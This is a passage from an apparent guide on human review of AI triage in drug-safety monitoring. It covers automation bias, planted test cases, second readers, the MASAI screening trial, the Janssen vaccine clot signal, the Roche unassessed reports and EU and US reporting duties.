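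Experience partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced readers gave the right rating 80% of the time and very experienced readers 82%. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers were right only 20% of the time and very experienced readers 46%.

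Both experiments contained far more wrong answers than a good system produces, because researchers need enough errors to count. In routine use, errors would be rarer and people would have more reason to trust the system. CIOMS names automation bias as a risk in pharmacovigilance, especially after a system has done well in validation. If errors occur naturally once in 5,000 reports, a team measuring this bias would need about 250,000 reports to collect 50 errors, so planting errors is the only practical way for most organisations to find out how their own staff behave.

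### Planted cases

Airports already plant such errors using threat image projection. The software inserts a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag and notifies the screener as soon as she finds it. Supervisors use the results to monitor performance, and US screeners who fall below the monthly standard must take remedial training.

Planting can also improve the search itself. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. One display in ten contained a T. In one part of the experiment, the researchers added 50 displays with feedback to 250 ordinary ones, either in a block halfway through or scattered among the rest. Both arrangements helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. Students also searched longer before answering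 "absent", about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

The benefit may be smaller for uncommon kinds of report. When students searched for both T and O, they improved mainly on the letter the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking suggested that planted targets drew the students' eyes towards similar shapes but did not make the search more thorough. If a safety team plants only narratives that mention a hospital, its reviewers may get better at spotting the word "hospital" but no better at noticing "eleven nights". Planted cases should therefore include swapped drugs, wrong dates, denied symptoms and phrases that imply harm without naming it.

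A further experiment by Becker and colleagues suggested that the benefit comes from making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain it. Planted cases must look real to have this effect. CREST's *What improves people's ability to detect rare targets* warns that projected threat images may not yet be realistic enough to change how common screeners think threats are. A text report is easier to imitate than an X-ray image, but reviewers will soon recognise a test if its narrative is tidier than those in real reports.

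The extra reading that planted cases create depends on which reports people are reviewing. An auditor with a sample of 3,000 set-aside reports would normally see no critical ones. Adding 30 planted cases would raise the share of critical reports to about 1% and add two and a half hours of reading. Raising the share among the flagged reports from 4.5% to 10% would take about 1,270 planted cases, more than the number of real critical reports.

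Other results are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites earlier work on seven countermeasures, of which only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and those also raised false alarms. In drug safety, false alarms take up assessors' time, and a reviewer who expects planted errors may start to change records that were right. An organisation that inserts test cases should count wrong corrections as well as misses.

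### Feedback, pace and breaks

Feedback after every answer is associated with a larger bias towards answering "absent". Summaries after a block of cases showed no reliable effect, though the evidence consists of six comparisons from one publication. In a mammography task with rare cancers, summaries that exaggerated participants' misses reversed the bias and made them too ready to report cancer. An employer could hardly deceive its safety staff this way for long, and doing so would cause extra false alarms. It can instead show reviewers the full text of every known miss, without sending them a confirmation for each ordinary report.

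Attempts to make people search more carefully have mostly failed. Becker and colleagues list experiments in which the effect persisted even when researchers showed people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at, or split each display in half. Recording people on video improved their detection overall but did not reduce the effect. These results give little reason to expect much from a minimum reading time or a reminder to concentrate.

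*Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* asked people in a laboratory to pick the item most like the target in every display, whether or not a target was present, and this greatly reduced the low-prevalence effect. At an airport, this method would pick an item from every bag, so staff would have to open them all. When other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the chosen item was a target, the effect came back. A safety team might ask a reader to choose the most worrying report from each batch of 50 and pass it to a colleague who judges it afresh. That would add one reading per batch, but nobody has tested it on case reports, and the colleague would face the same kind of decision that brought the effect back.

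Shorter sessions have less evidence behind them than their popularity suggests. Dewis and colleagues compared levels of prevalence, not session lengths, so their study does not show whether breaks reduce mind-wandering. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) ran a trial in English breast screening that covered about 1.2 million women. Two people read each set of mammograms, and in half the batches the second reader read them in the opposite order, so that the two would not be tired at the same point. This did not increase the number of cancers they found. Breaks may still be good for staff, but managers should not count on them to catch rare errors that reviewers would otherwise miss.

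### Independent judgement, second readers and explanations

Reviewers can form an independent judgment by recording an answer before they see the machine's. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI assistance. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether the AI was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Judging first protects reviewers' independence, but it also makes them more likely to stick to their own mistakes.

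It is also slow, because the reviewer must do the whole task before the software can help. A team could reserve it for a random sample and for the few fields where errors do the most harm, such as the suspect drug and seriousness. The team could also use the sample to measure how often reviewers change a correct answer to match the software's.

A second reader helps if the two readers miss different reports. Suppose each reader misses 30% of the critical reports the program flags, and a report goes forward if either reader picks it. If they fail independently, together they miss only 9% of these reports, and overall recall, including the program's own misses, is 86.5%. But rarity affects both readers, so their misses may overlap. If the second reader misses 60% of the reports the first missed, together they miss 18%, and overall recall is 77.9%.

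The rule for combining the two readers' answers matters just as much. If both must agree before a report goes forward, two independent readers pass only 49% of critical reports, fewer than one reader would alone. Letting either reader escalate a report sends more false alarms to assessors. Experiments on pairs of searchers have given mixed results, and a second reader who can see the first reader's decision hardly gives an independent opinion. Where staff are short, a sensible compromise is to let one person escalate a report but require two to dismiss a flag for a grave event.

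So far, explaining the AI's answers to reviewers has done little to help them catch its errors. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians written cases with chest X-rays. Their diagnostic accuracy was 73.0% without AI and 11.3 percentage points lower with a deliberately biased model. When the model also highlighted the parts of the image behind its answer, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, even though those parts often had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

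Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI mean the "end of history" for pharmacovigilance automation?*, add that explanations often increase the mental effort of a decision and may not match how experts reason. Linking each field to its source line is a more modest aid, though it won't show reviewers the lines the software didn't use.

### Does human review add accuracy?

In *The Limits of Clinician Vigilance as an AI Safety Bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) doubt that clinicians' vigilance is a dependable safeguard against AI errors. The experiments on rare targets and automation bias support them. A safety case that relies only on a qualified person reviewing every output assumes a skill that these experiments show people lack when errors are rare.

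Ball and Dal Pan seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in 2022, when they called for keeping people in the loop because the algorithms were not good enough to run alone. But they added the condition that an organisation should check that people and software together perform at least as well as the people-only process they replace, and should formally revalidate the system after every retraining. They listed quality assurance for such combined systems as an unsolved problem.

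In August 2026, Wu and colleagues, including Ball, accepted that software can increasingly check completeness, detect duplicates and extract facts, but they wanted people to keep making the final decisions. In a pilot study on a single series of cases, a language model tended to call ambiguous reports assessable when human reviewers thought the cause could not be judged. In another pilot, a small model trained for the task scored an F1 of 0.54 at extracting safety concepts from FDA narratives, and Llama-4 scored 0.42 without special training. Newer models may do better, and the scoring penalised answers that marked slightly the wrong stretch of text.

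They also argue that an assessment must convince experts and that, for now, only people can judge whether it deserves trust. This supports making a person responsible for the decision, but it doesn't show that the person will notice an error.

Much of the dispute disappears once recall and precision are considered separately. Suppose people working alone find 70% of critical reports, the program finds 95%, and readers who check its flags miss 30% of the critical ones. Together, the program and readers find 66.5% of critical reports, which is worse than either alone and fails the test that Ball and Dal Pan set. But 95.5% of the program's flags are false alarms. If the readers wrongly keep only 1% of those, precision rises from 4.5% to about 77%. Human review in this arrangement loses some critical reports but makes the output usable for assessors.

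Human review is most likely to add recall when reviewers have evidence that the software did not use, such as the original letter or the patient's other reports. It also helps when reviewers judge an open question, such as cause, instead of watching for a lapse in a long run of correct answers. It is least likely to help when a tired coder confirms a field that is nearly always right. An organisation can find out whether its human review adds recall by planting errors and measuring recall for the software alone, people alone and both together.

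### The MASAI trial

The best test of using fewer human readings comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to this double reading or to reading supported by AI. In the AI group, software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on examinations with higher scores.

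Counting the cancers found at screening is not enough to judge such a change, because that count leaves out the cancers that screening missed. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening. They published these results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
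|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the trial shows that screening with AI was not appreciably worse by this measure, but not that it prevented interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers found at screening might never have caused harm.

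The result weakens the assumption that cutting human readings must reduce safety. It also fits the research on rare targets, since the software put many of the cancers into a small group where radiologists would see them more often. But it doesn't support leaving reports unread, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores, whereas a report that a drug-safety program sets aside may never be read. The trial also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the software and how much from the radiologists, because it compared two complete screening procedures.

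Breast screening also has advantages that pharmacovigilance lacks. Mammograms are standardised images and the target is one disease, while case reports arrive as letters, forms and e-mails about any harm from a medicine. Screening programmes record who attended, and cancer registries later reveal most of the cancers that readers missed. Nobody does similar follow-up on the patients whose reports were set aside. A comparable trial in drug safety would randomly assign incoming reports to the present process or to one with fewer readings. An independent panel would then have to search both groups for missed critical reports.

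## Act on a caught error before it harms patients

When a reviewer catches an error like the one in the father's report, the centre should correct the case and carry out a look-back. Correcting the case means repairing the record, every copy that went out with the wrong information, and the patient's treatment if there is still time. A look-back means finding out whether the same error affected other reports, and stopping it. Different people can do these jobs at the same time. Neither job should wait for the other, because a patient may stay on the wrong drug for weeks if the centre starts with a technical investigation, and dozens of identical errors may stay in its database if it only corrects the case.

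### Correct the case

The faulty record has probably reached other organisations, and the WHO's database and the company that makes terbinafine may both hold a copy that shows one mild rash. The centre should send them an amended version under the original case number, because a report with a new number could make one patient count against two drugs. The maker of lamotrigine also needs the report. The software classed a hospital case as non-serious, so the centre may already have missed a legal deadline. If so, it should submit the report at once and explain the delay later.

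The hospital stopped the father's "Lamicil", so its doctors probably knew which drug he was taking, but somebody should check. If his family doctor's notes attribute the reaction to terbinafine, another doctor could prescribe lamotrigine and cause it again. A monitoring centre doesn't treat patients, so its medical assessor should call the prescriber, with the daughter's agreement, and explain what the report suggests and what is still unconfirmed. If the photograph of the box shows Lamisil, someone should call the pharmacy the same day, because he went without his seizure medicine and other customers may have the wrong box too.

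### Look for the same error elsewhere

A look-back starts with a searchable description of the fault. The description "the software replaced an unknown name with the nearest one in its dictionary" covers a whole class of errors, including hydralazine recorded for hydroxyzine, whereas staff searching for "the software misread Lamicil" will find only one record.

Staff then need to know when the fault began. It may have been there since the centre installed the matching program, or it may have come with a later dictionary update. The version history should show which. If it doesn't, staff have to search back to the first report the program handled.

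Suppose the centre holds 400 terbinafine reports from that period. Reading them at five minutes each would take about 33 hours and would miss any errors involving other drugs. A better search compares the drug name in each original report with the coded drug and lists any mismatches. Staff should also read a random sample of the records the search did not list, in case they have misunderstood the fault.

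Meanwhile, the software is processing new reports. The centre could switch off nearest-name matching so that a person sees every unknown name. If the fault can't be isolated this way, people may have to read all reports of the affected kind until the repaired program passes its tests. Those tests should include the old test set as well as the errors just found, because a repair can cause new faults. For example, a rule that rejects a drug name whenever the dose looks wrong would also reject correct names in reports of overdoses.

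Moving reports between drugs changes the counts, so the statistical screening has to run again. Returning one misfiled report to the right drug could raise a flag that should have appeared months earlier. If several corrected reports describe similar harm, assessors should open a signal investigation. Because that investigation concerns the medicine, it should stay open even after the developers have repaired the software.

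### Clots with low platelets after COVID-19 vaccines

In early 2021, some people who had received AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine developed blood clots in unusual places, such as the veins that drain the brain. They also had few platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. According to *Cerebral venous thrombosis after COVID-19 vaccination* (Gürtler, Seitz and Schramm, 2021), surveillance of the vaccine revealed this combination. Two groups of doctors published European case series on 9 April.

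Like the AstraZeneca vaccine, the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) vaccine uses a modified adenovirus. The FDA authorised the Janssen vaccine on 27 February. On 13 April, the FDA and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing its use after six reports of clots in the brain's veins with low platelets. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, by MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021), describes the decisions that followed.

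Laboratory work had already suggested a mechanism. Patients had antibodies against platelet factor 4 (PF4), a protein that platelets release. The illness resembled a rare reaction to heparin, a common treatment for clots, so heparin might make these patients worse. On the day of the pause, the CDC sent doctors an alert about diagnosis and treatment, which advised them to avoid heparin and consult a blood specialist. The alert was the most direct way to help people who had already received the vaccine, since a pause could only protect those who had not.

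Diagnosis could still be difficult. *COVID-19 Pathogenesis* describes a 48-year-old US woman who had abdominal pain, massive clots in her abdominal veins and then a clot in the brain. She had already received heparin when a test for antibodies to PF4 bound to heparin came back negative. A related test then gave a result more than six times the upper limit of normal. A reviewer who had dismissed her report after the negative test would have missed a true case.

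The search for more cases continued during the pause. By 21 April, CDC and FDA physicians had confirmed 15, all in women, 13 of whom were under 50. Symptoms had begun 6 to 15 days after vaccination. All 15 women had been hospitalized, 12 in intensive care, and three had died.

| Count | Cases | Doses | Cases per million doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause, brain clots only | 6 | 6.8 million | 0.9 |
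| 21 April 2021 | 15 | 7.98 million | 1.9 |
| Later count, people vaccinated before the pause | 39 | About 8 million | 4.9 |
| 12 June 2022, first doses | 60 | Over 17 million | 3.5 |

The figure of 39 comes from the advisory committee's December 2021 update, *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*, and the last row comes from *Activation of coagulation and proinflammatory pathways in thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*. At the end of the pause, officials knew of fewer than half the cases among people who had already received the vaccine. Most of the other patients had probably fallen ill by then, because symptoms typically began about eight days after the injection. Doctors had not yet diagnosed or reported their cases, or reviewers had not yet confirmed them.

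The early pattern was also misleading about who was at risk. By the end of August, 17 of the 54 known patients were men, at least two of whom had received the vaccine before the pause. A look-back limited to young women would have missed them. The vaccine's main trial had included one such case in a man.

The pause ended on 23 April, when the advisory committee voted 10 to 4 to keep recommending the vaccine for all adults. A new warning described the risk, mainly to women aged 18 to 49. The four who voted against wanted stronger wording about these women. In December the committee advised people to choose an mRNA vaccine over Janssen's, and in May 2022 the FDA limited the Janssen vaccine to adults who could not or would not take another.

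### What doctors, reviewers and statistics contributed

Doctors recognised the unusual combination, sent in reports and ran the antibody tests. Reviewers obtained the medical records, confirmed which reports met the definition and looked for patients who did not fit the first description. *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Shay, Gee and colleagues, 2021) reports that this review found three more patients whose clots were outside the brain's veins. One had a headache and weakness on her left side, another a swollen, bruised leg, and the third nausea, breathlessness and confusion. Their first symptoms did not link them, but all three had clots in large vessels and platelet counts of 60,000 or less, against a normal minimum of 150,000.

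The reviewers had to find these cases among 13,725 reports, 97% of which were non-serious. Headache, a possible symptom of a brain clot, appeared in more than a third of the reports. Timing was a better clue than the symptom. In v-safe, a CDC programme that surveyed vaccinated people by text message, about half of those who answered on the day after vaccination had a headache, compared with only 7% on day 7. A bad headache that started in the second week was therefore unusual. V-safe itself was unlikely to find the syndrome, because at 4.9 cases per million its 338,765 participants would have included one or two patients, and its daily surveys ended a day before symptoms typically began.

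The contribution of statistical screening is less clear. Neither MacNeil's team nor Shay's reports what the screening found that spring, so their accounts don't show whether it missed the problem. Under the formula for the information component, six reports of one event raise a flag if fewer than about 1.9 were expected. With 13,725 reports on the Janssen vaccine, brain-vein clots would have to make up less than 1.4 in 10,000 of all reports in the database to meet that threshold. They may well have been that rare before the publicity. Park, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Cerebral Venous Thrombosis with mRNA COVID-19 Vaccines*, found them in about 6.6 of every 10,000 WHO reports on mRNA vaccines, but by then doctors were looking for them.

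A flag for clots alone would not have identified the syndrome. Park and colleagues found that brain-vein clots were disproportionately common in reports on mRNA vaccines as well. *Profiling COVID-19 Vaccine Adverse Events by Statistical and Ontological Analysis* found that clots in general were disproportionately common in US reports on both the Janssen and Pfizer vaccines. Studies of patient records distinguish the vaccines better. *Comparative risk of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome or thromboembolic events* cites a British analysis that compared the same people at different times. Brain-vein clots occurred at 1.93 times the usual rate in the 28 days after the AstraZeneca vaccine, with no increase after Pfizer's.

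Comparing reports with the background rate could also mislead. In early April 2021, EudraVigilance held 169 reports of brain-vein clots among 34 million people who had received the AstraZeneca vaccine. *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after COVID-19 Vaccination* suggests that the total of these and abdominal clots might still be within the expected range, given background rates for brain-vein clots of 2 to 16 per million people a year. But those rates are annual, and the vaccine had been in general use for only about 13 weeks. Even at the highest rate, 169 brain-vein clots among 34 million people would take about 16 weeks. The number was therefore high even without considering the low platelets, although publicity may have increased it.

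The evidence best supports the view that doctors supplied the clinical idea and reviewers found the cases that matched it. Once somebody had defined the combination of a clot and low platelets, software could search for reports that mentioned both. It could not have searched for the syndrome by name, because Shay and colleagues were still calling it "a newly defined condition" in May 2021.

### The unassessed Roche reports

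People at least read the clotting reports. Two older cases show what can happen when reports are not properly assessed individually. Both were process failures, and neither involved AI.

In early 2012, inspectors from the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, made a routine visit to the drug company Roche. The company identified about 80,000 reports that nobody had checked for suspected adverse reactions. The reports included 15,161 deaths, according to the European Medicines Agency (2012). They came from a US programme that helped patients with insurance and payment for their medicines. The programme recorded every patient death, whatever the cause, partly because it had to manage insurance payments and shipments. Many of the deaths may have been caused by the patients' diseases, but nobody could know which without assessing them.

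*Roche v SOS for Health* (Carr, 2014), a High Court judgment on Roche's challenge to a later inspection, explains how the reports were lost. Roche's US subsidiary Genentech ran the programme with outside contractors. The inspectors found that Genentech and one contractor, McKesson, had received reports of adverse events and failed to pass them on. They made three "critical" findings, the most severe grade. Fox News' *European Union clears Roche drugs after probe into lax safety reports* says the programme dated back to 1997, so the failure may have lasted up to 15 years. If staff who handle insurance claims don't recognise a safety report and so don't pass it on, the drug-safety department can't assess it.

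The European Medicines Agency required Roche to send every known reportable event to the authorities immediately. Roche also had to evaluate each of the 80,000 reports, follow them up where appropriate, and explain how it would process such reports correctly in future. The agency also listed problems outside the US programme, involving about 23,000 suspected reactions from other reporting systems and about 600 from clinical trials.

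The size of the look-back kept changing. Roche soon gave a figure lower than 80,000, which the authorities still had to verify. Then, between May and July 2013, it told the agency that Genentech had found about 1.2 million additional records from the programme. These records might contain safety information, so somebody had to check them, but they did not represent 1.2 million adverse events. At five minutes each, checking 80,000 reports would take four people most of a year, and checking 1.2 million records in the same time would take more than 50. The MHRA brought its next inspection forward to examine how Roche was reviewing the records. An organisation planning a look-back should list every place where reports could be stored, including its contractors' systems, before it announces a total.

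The European Medicines Agency later reviewed the added data for 19 medicines authorised across the EU and others authorised nationally. It found no important new safety concerns and did not change its advice on any of them. This is reassuring about the medicines, but the delay could still have harmed patients, because the agency assessed whether the balance of benefit and risk had changed, not whether prompt follow-up could have helped individual patients. Roche was still sending data when the review ended.

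The European Commission closed its case against Roche in December 2017, more than five years after the first inspection, satisfied with the company's corrections. Roche accepted all the inspection findings in a statement reproduced in the European Medicines Agency's *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche*.

### Summary reports on surgical staplers

From 1997, the FDA let some makers of medical devices send quarterly summaries of certain well-known problems instead of a report on each event. It had granted 108 of these exemptions by the time it ended the programme, called alternative summary reporting, in 2019. Jeff Shuren, the head of its device centre, said that year in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that the summaries left staff more time for new and poorly understood risks. This reasoning resembles the case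 for letting software set aside routine drug reports.

Medtech Insight's *FDA Quietly Sunsetting Summary Reporting Program For Adverse Events* dates the inclusion of surgical staplers in the summary reporting program to January 2001. Surgeons use staplers to cut and seal tissue and blood vessels, and one that fails to seal can cause severe bleeding or infection. The FDA received the summaries, but doctors could not see them in its public database, MAUDE. In 2016, MAUDE showed fewer than 100 stapler injuries, while the agency accepted nearly 10,000 stapler reports into the summary database. A Michigan surgeon who suspected a problem had searched MAUDE and found nothing, according to KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*.

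In 2019 the FDA first disclosed more than 56,000 stapler malfunctions from 2011 to 2018, bringing the total of malfunction and injury reports for those years to nearly 110,000. MedTech Dive counts more than six million reports across all devices over the life of the summary reporting scheme.

Unlike in the Roche case, these reports did reach the regulator, but the scheme had reduced them to entries in a summary on the assumption that more reports of a known problem would add little. One report may add little, but the total helps show how often the problem occurs. A surgeon may know that staplers sometimes misfire without knowing how often, and the frequency would lead her to choose another technique for a large blood vessel. From 2017 manufacturers had to file a public companion report with each summary, but it gave only some of the information, including the number of events in the quarter.

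An FDA review found reports of 366 deaths, over 9,000 serious injuries and more than 32,000 malfunctions involving staplers, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA shutters its alternative device report database*. KFF Health News counted more than 400 deaths in MAUDE since 2011, though the two death counts may cover different periods. Some reports described user mistakes, such as choosing the wrong cartridge size, and a report of a death doesn't prove that the stapler caused it. The makers always had to report deaths individually, so the scheme did not hide those. No one appears to have estimated how many injuries earlier disclosure would have prevented.

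Until then, the FDA had regulated staplers in its lowest-risk class. It withdrew the staplers' exemption in February 2019 and proposed a stricter class, which its advisers supported in May. It formally ended the whole scheme in June. The replacement programme allows summaries only for malfunctions and makes them public. Manufacturers must report each death or serious injury individually. A drug-safety team could adopt a similar limit, so that no automatic rule exempts a possible death or serious injury from individual assessment.

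### Estimate the harm prevented

A simple formula gives a rough value for catching a problem sooner:

Cases prevented = people exposed per month × risk per person × months gained × share of cases the measure prevents

The Janssen vaccine provides an example. The CDC's model assumed that vaccination would resume at half its previous rate, reaching 9.8 million people in six months and causing 26 cases of clots with low platelets. That is about 1.63 million people a month at a risk of 2.65 per million. If reviewers found the problem one month earlier, and the resulting warning prevented half the cases, the benefit would be:

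1.63 million × 2.65 per million × 1 × 0.5 ≈ 2.2 cases

With the later risk estimate of 4.9 per million, the result rises to 4.0, or to 8.0 if the measure stopped all use of the vaccine. The result varies almost fourfold although the exposure and the time gained are the same.

The formula also leaves out the harm a safety measure can cause. The CDC used a model to compare vaccinating all adults with vaccinating only those aged 50 or over.

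| Over six months | All adults | Aged 50 or over |
|---|---|---|
| People vaccinated | 9.8 million | 3.6 million |
| Expected cases of clots with low platelets | 26 | 2 |
| COVID-19 deaths prevented | 586 to 1,435 | 54 to 257 |

Restricting the vaccine would have avoided 24 clotting cases, but on these figures at least 500 more people would have died of COVID-19. The comparison depends on how many of the younger adults would have taken another vaccine instead, which nobody could know in April 2021. A safety measure can also affect people outside the group it is meant to protect. In US surveys, willingness to take the Janssen vaccine fell from 49% before the pause to 19% by 19 April. Surveys gave conflicting results on whether the pause made people more or less willing to be vaccinated at all.

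The time gained is usually the least reliable number, because it depends on when somebody else would have found the problem. By 13 April, European doctors had published descriptions of the syndrome and US officials knew what to look for. A US reviewer who recognised a case may have brought the decision forward by a few days, or not at all. Crediting that reviewer with every later case prevented would count the same benefit several times, since the doctors who reported the patients and the laboratories that tested them could claim the same cases.

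The effect of the measure is also hard to isolate, even by comparing rates before and after the pause. The first 8 million doses led to 39 known cases, or 4.9 per million, and the next 9 million or so led to about 21, or 2.3 per million. If the rate had not changed, there would have been about 23 more cases. But some of the difference could come from changes in who was being vaccinated, or from doctors reporting fewer cases as public attention faded. Warnings can also fail, as the ban on combining cerivastatin with gemfibrozil showed. And the formula counts only people who avoid the harm, so it leaves out the benefit of better treatment for those who fall ill, such as the benefit of the advice against heparin.

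These difficulties help to explain why there seems to be no published estimate of the harm prevented by the Janssen pause. Organisations can at least measure how much earlier their reviewers find a signal than their software would have alone. If they keep the software's original codes alongside the reviewers' corrections, they can run the statistical screening on both versions of the data. If the screening flags a signal in March with the corrections but not until July without them, the reviewers gained four months over the software, although an outside doctor might still have noticed the problem in April.

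## Meet the regulatory requirements and keep the evidence

The software's original codes and the reviewers' corrections can also serve as legal evidence. If an inspector asks why nobody read a particular report, the company has to answer from its records. Some of the inspector's questions are based on binding law and others on guidance, which describes one way to comply. A company may use a different method if it can show that it satisfies the law. The general duties in medicines law apply to every tool, while most texts written specifically about AI are guidance.

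### Duties that apply whatever tool does the work

EU Directive 2001/83/EC and the US regulation 21 CFR 314.80 set the deadlines for companies to report adverse reactions to drugs on the market. A parallel US rule covers vaccines and other biological products.

| Type of case | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and not on the product label | 15 days | 15 days |
| Serious but already on the label | 15 days | Periodic report |
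| Non-serious | 90 days, for cases in the EU | Periodic report |

US periodic reports are due every quarter for the first three years after approval and then once a year. EU national authorities must send the reports they receive to EudraVigilance within the same 15-day and 90-day deadlines.

In the case of the father who took "Lamicil", a wrong code made the reporting deadline look later than it was. If the centre that received his daughter's e-mail on 12 March is in an EU country, it must send the report by 27 March. The software classed the case as non-serious, so the deadline appeared to be 10 June. The original e-mail mentioned the hospital stay, so the centre can't restart the count on the day a reader notices it.

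If the same thing had happened in the US, the reporting deadline would also have depended on the drug name. The US label for lamotrigine already warns of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, so a confirmed case would go into a periodic report. If software records the wrong drug, it compares the event with the wrong label and can get the deadline wrong, even when it correctly classes the case as serious.

Under EU guidance, the time limit for submitting a case starts running when anyone working for the company, including a contractor, receives a report with the four elements of a valid case. It keeps running even if a program then sets the report aside.

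The law also covers the system used to produce the reports. Commission Implementing Regulation 520/2012 requires companies to have written procedures, enough trained staff and regular audits. Each company must also keep a pharmacovigilance system master file, which describes its whole safety system and must be given to inspectors if they ask for it. The file has to list the computer systems that receive, record and report safety information, and assess whether they are fit for purpose. This requirement covers language models as well as older databases. US companies must have written procedures for receiving, evaluating and reporting adverse events, and must keep their records for ten years.

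Regulation 520/2012 lets companies subcontract safety tasks but holds them fully responsible for the work. An amendment that took effect in February 2026, Regulation 2025/1466, tightened the rules for these contracts. The Roche case shows why this matters, since some of the lost reports had been with a contractor. FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) says companies also remain responsible for surveillance and reporting "regardless of the technology utilized".

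Blaming the software is therefore a poor defence. Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026) describes an April 2026 FDA warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used an AI tool to write specifications, procedures and control records. When investigators found gaps in the validation of its manufacturing process, company representatives allegedly said the AI had not told them about the requirement. The letter concerned manufacturing quality, but a regulator would be unlikely to accept the same explanation from a safety department for a late report.

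A company that buys its software needs a contract that lets it meet these duties. At a minimum, the contract should require the vendor to give notice before changing the model, hand over the logs, and disclose errors that other customers have found.

### What regulators and CIOMS expect of human review

The CIOMS report is the most detailed text on AI in pharmacovigilance, but CIOMS does not make law, and the report carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily those of the members' employers. CIOMS expects a risk assessment that justifies leaving people out of a process, as well as measures to reduce the risk. An assessment that counts only the hours saved would not be enough. On its page for Working Group XIV, which wrote the report, CIOMS warns that automation aimed only at efficiency and financial targets could remove the value that people add.

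CIOMS also accepts that human review does not guarantee accurate output. It suggests that a system that performs well may need its own monitoring strategy because of the low prevalence effect, but it does not set one out. It advises reviewers to give priority to samples of the affected output after each change to a system. If a centre replaces its drug dictionary, for example, reviewers should look first at reports with newly matched names.

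**The FDA's draft guidance** covers AI that produces information to support regulatory decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. One of its examples is identifying, evaluating and processing adverse event reports. It excludes tools that only make internal work more efficient and do not affect patient safety. A triage program that screens out reports so that nobody reads them can affect patients, so it belongs within the scope even if the company describes it as an efficiency tool.

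The FDA proposes seven steps. The company defines the question the model will help answer, describes the model's role, and grades the risk. It then plans how to show that the output is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures from it, and decides whether the model is good enough for that role.

The risk grade combines model influence (the weight of the model's output relative to other evidence) and decision consequence (the severity and likelihood of harm from a wrong decision). The higher the risk, the stricter the performance criteria should be and the more detail the FDA may request.

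Two hypothetical examples show how the grading works. In one, a model alone determines which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. The model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, so the risk is high. In the other, an AI system checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug, while the manufacturer separately measures a sample from each batch. The consequence is high because a wrong volume could lead to dosing errors, but the separate measurements make the model's influence low, so the risk is medium.

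The reasoning about vials does not apply well to rare reports. A faulty filling machine will probably affect many vials, so a small sample can reveal the fault. In the earlier million-report example, only one set-aside report in 19,600 was a miss. An auditor who read 50 of those reports a day would find a miss about once every 392 working days. A company should not give its triage program a lower risk grade because of a sample like that.

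Having a person confirm each output can also make the model's influence look lower than it is. If reviewers accept nearly every output, the model is in effect making the decisions. A company that claims low influence should be able to show how often its reviewers reject wrong outputs.

The guidance is a draft that the FDA labels "Not for implementation", and no final version appears to have been published by October 2026. Even a final version would contain recommendations that companies could meet in other ways. Companies normally keep their pharmacovigilance procedures for inspection rather than send them to the FDA, so the draft allows them to complete the seven steps without consulting the agency first. Companies that want to discuss AI or other new tools with the FDA can use its Emerging Drug Safety Technology Program, set up in June 2024.

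**The EMA** finalised a reflection paper on AI in the life of a medicine in September 2024. According to CIOMS, it distinguishes systems with "high patient risk", which affect patient safety, from those with "high regulatory impact", which substantially affect a regulator's decisions. The company has to validate the model, monitor and document its performance, and include the model in the company's pharmacovigilance system. The EMA allows more flexibility in pharmacovigilance than in some other fields, for example to improve the severity scoring of reports. A company that uses this flexibility to let a model keep learning from new reports must also track what changed, because an audit of an earlier version may not apply to the current one.

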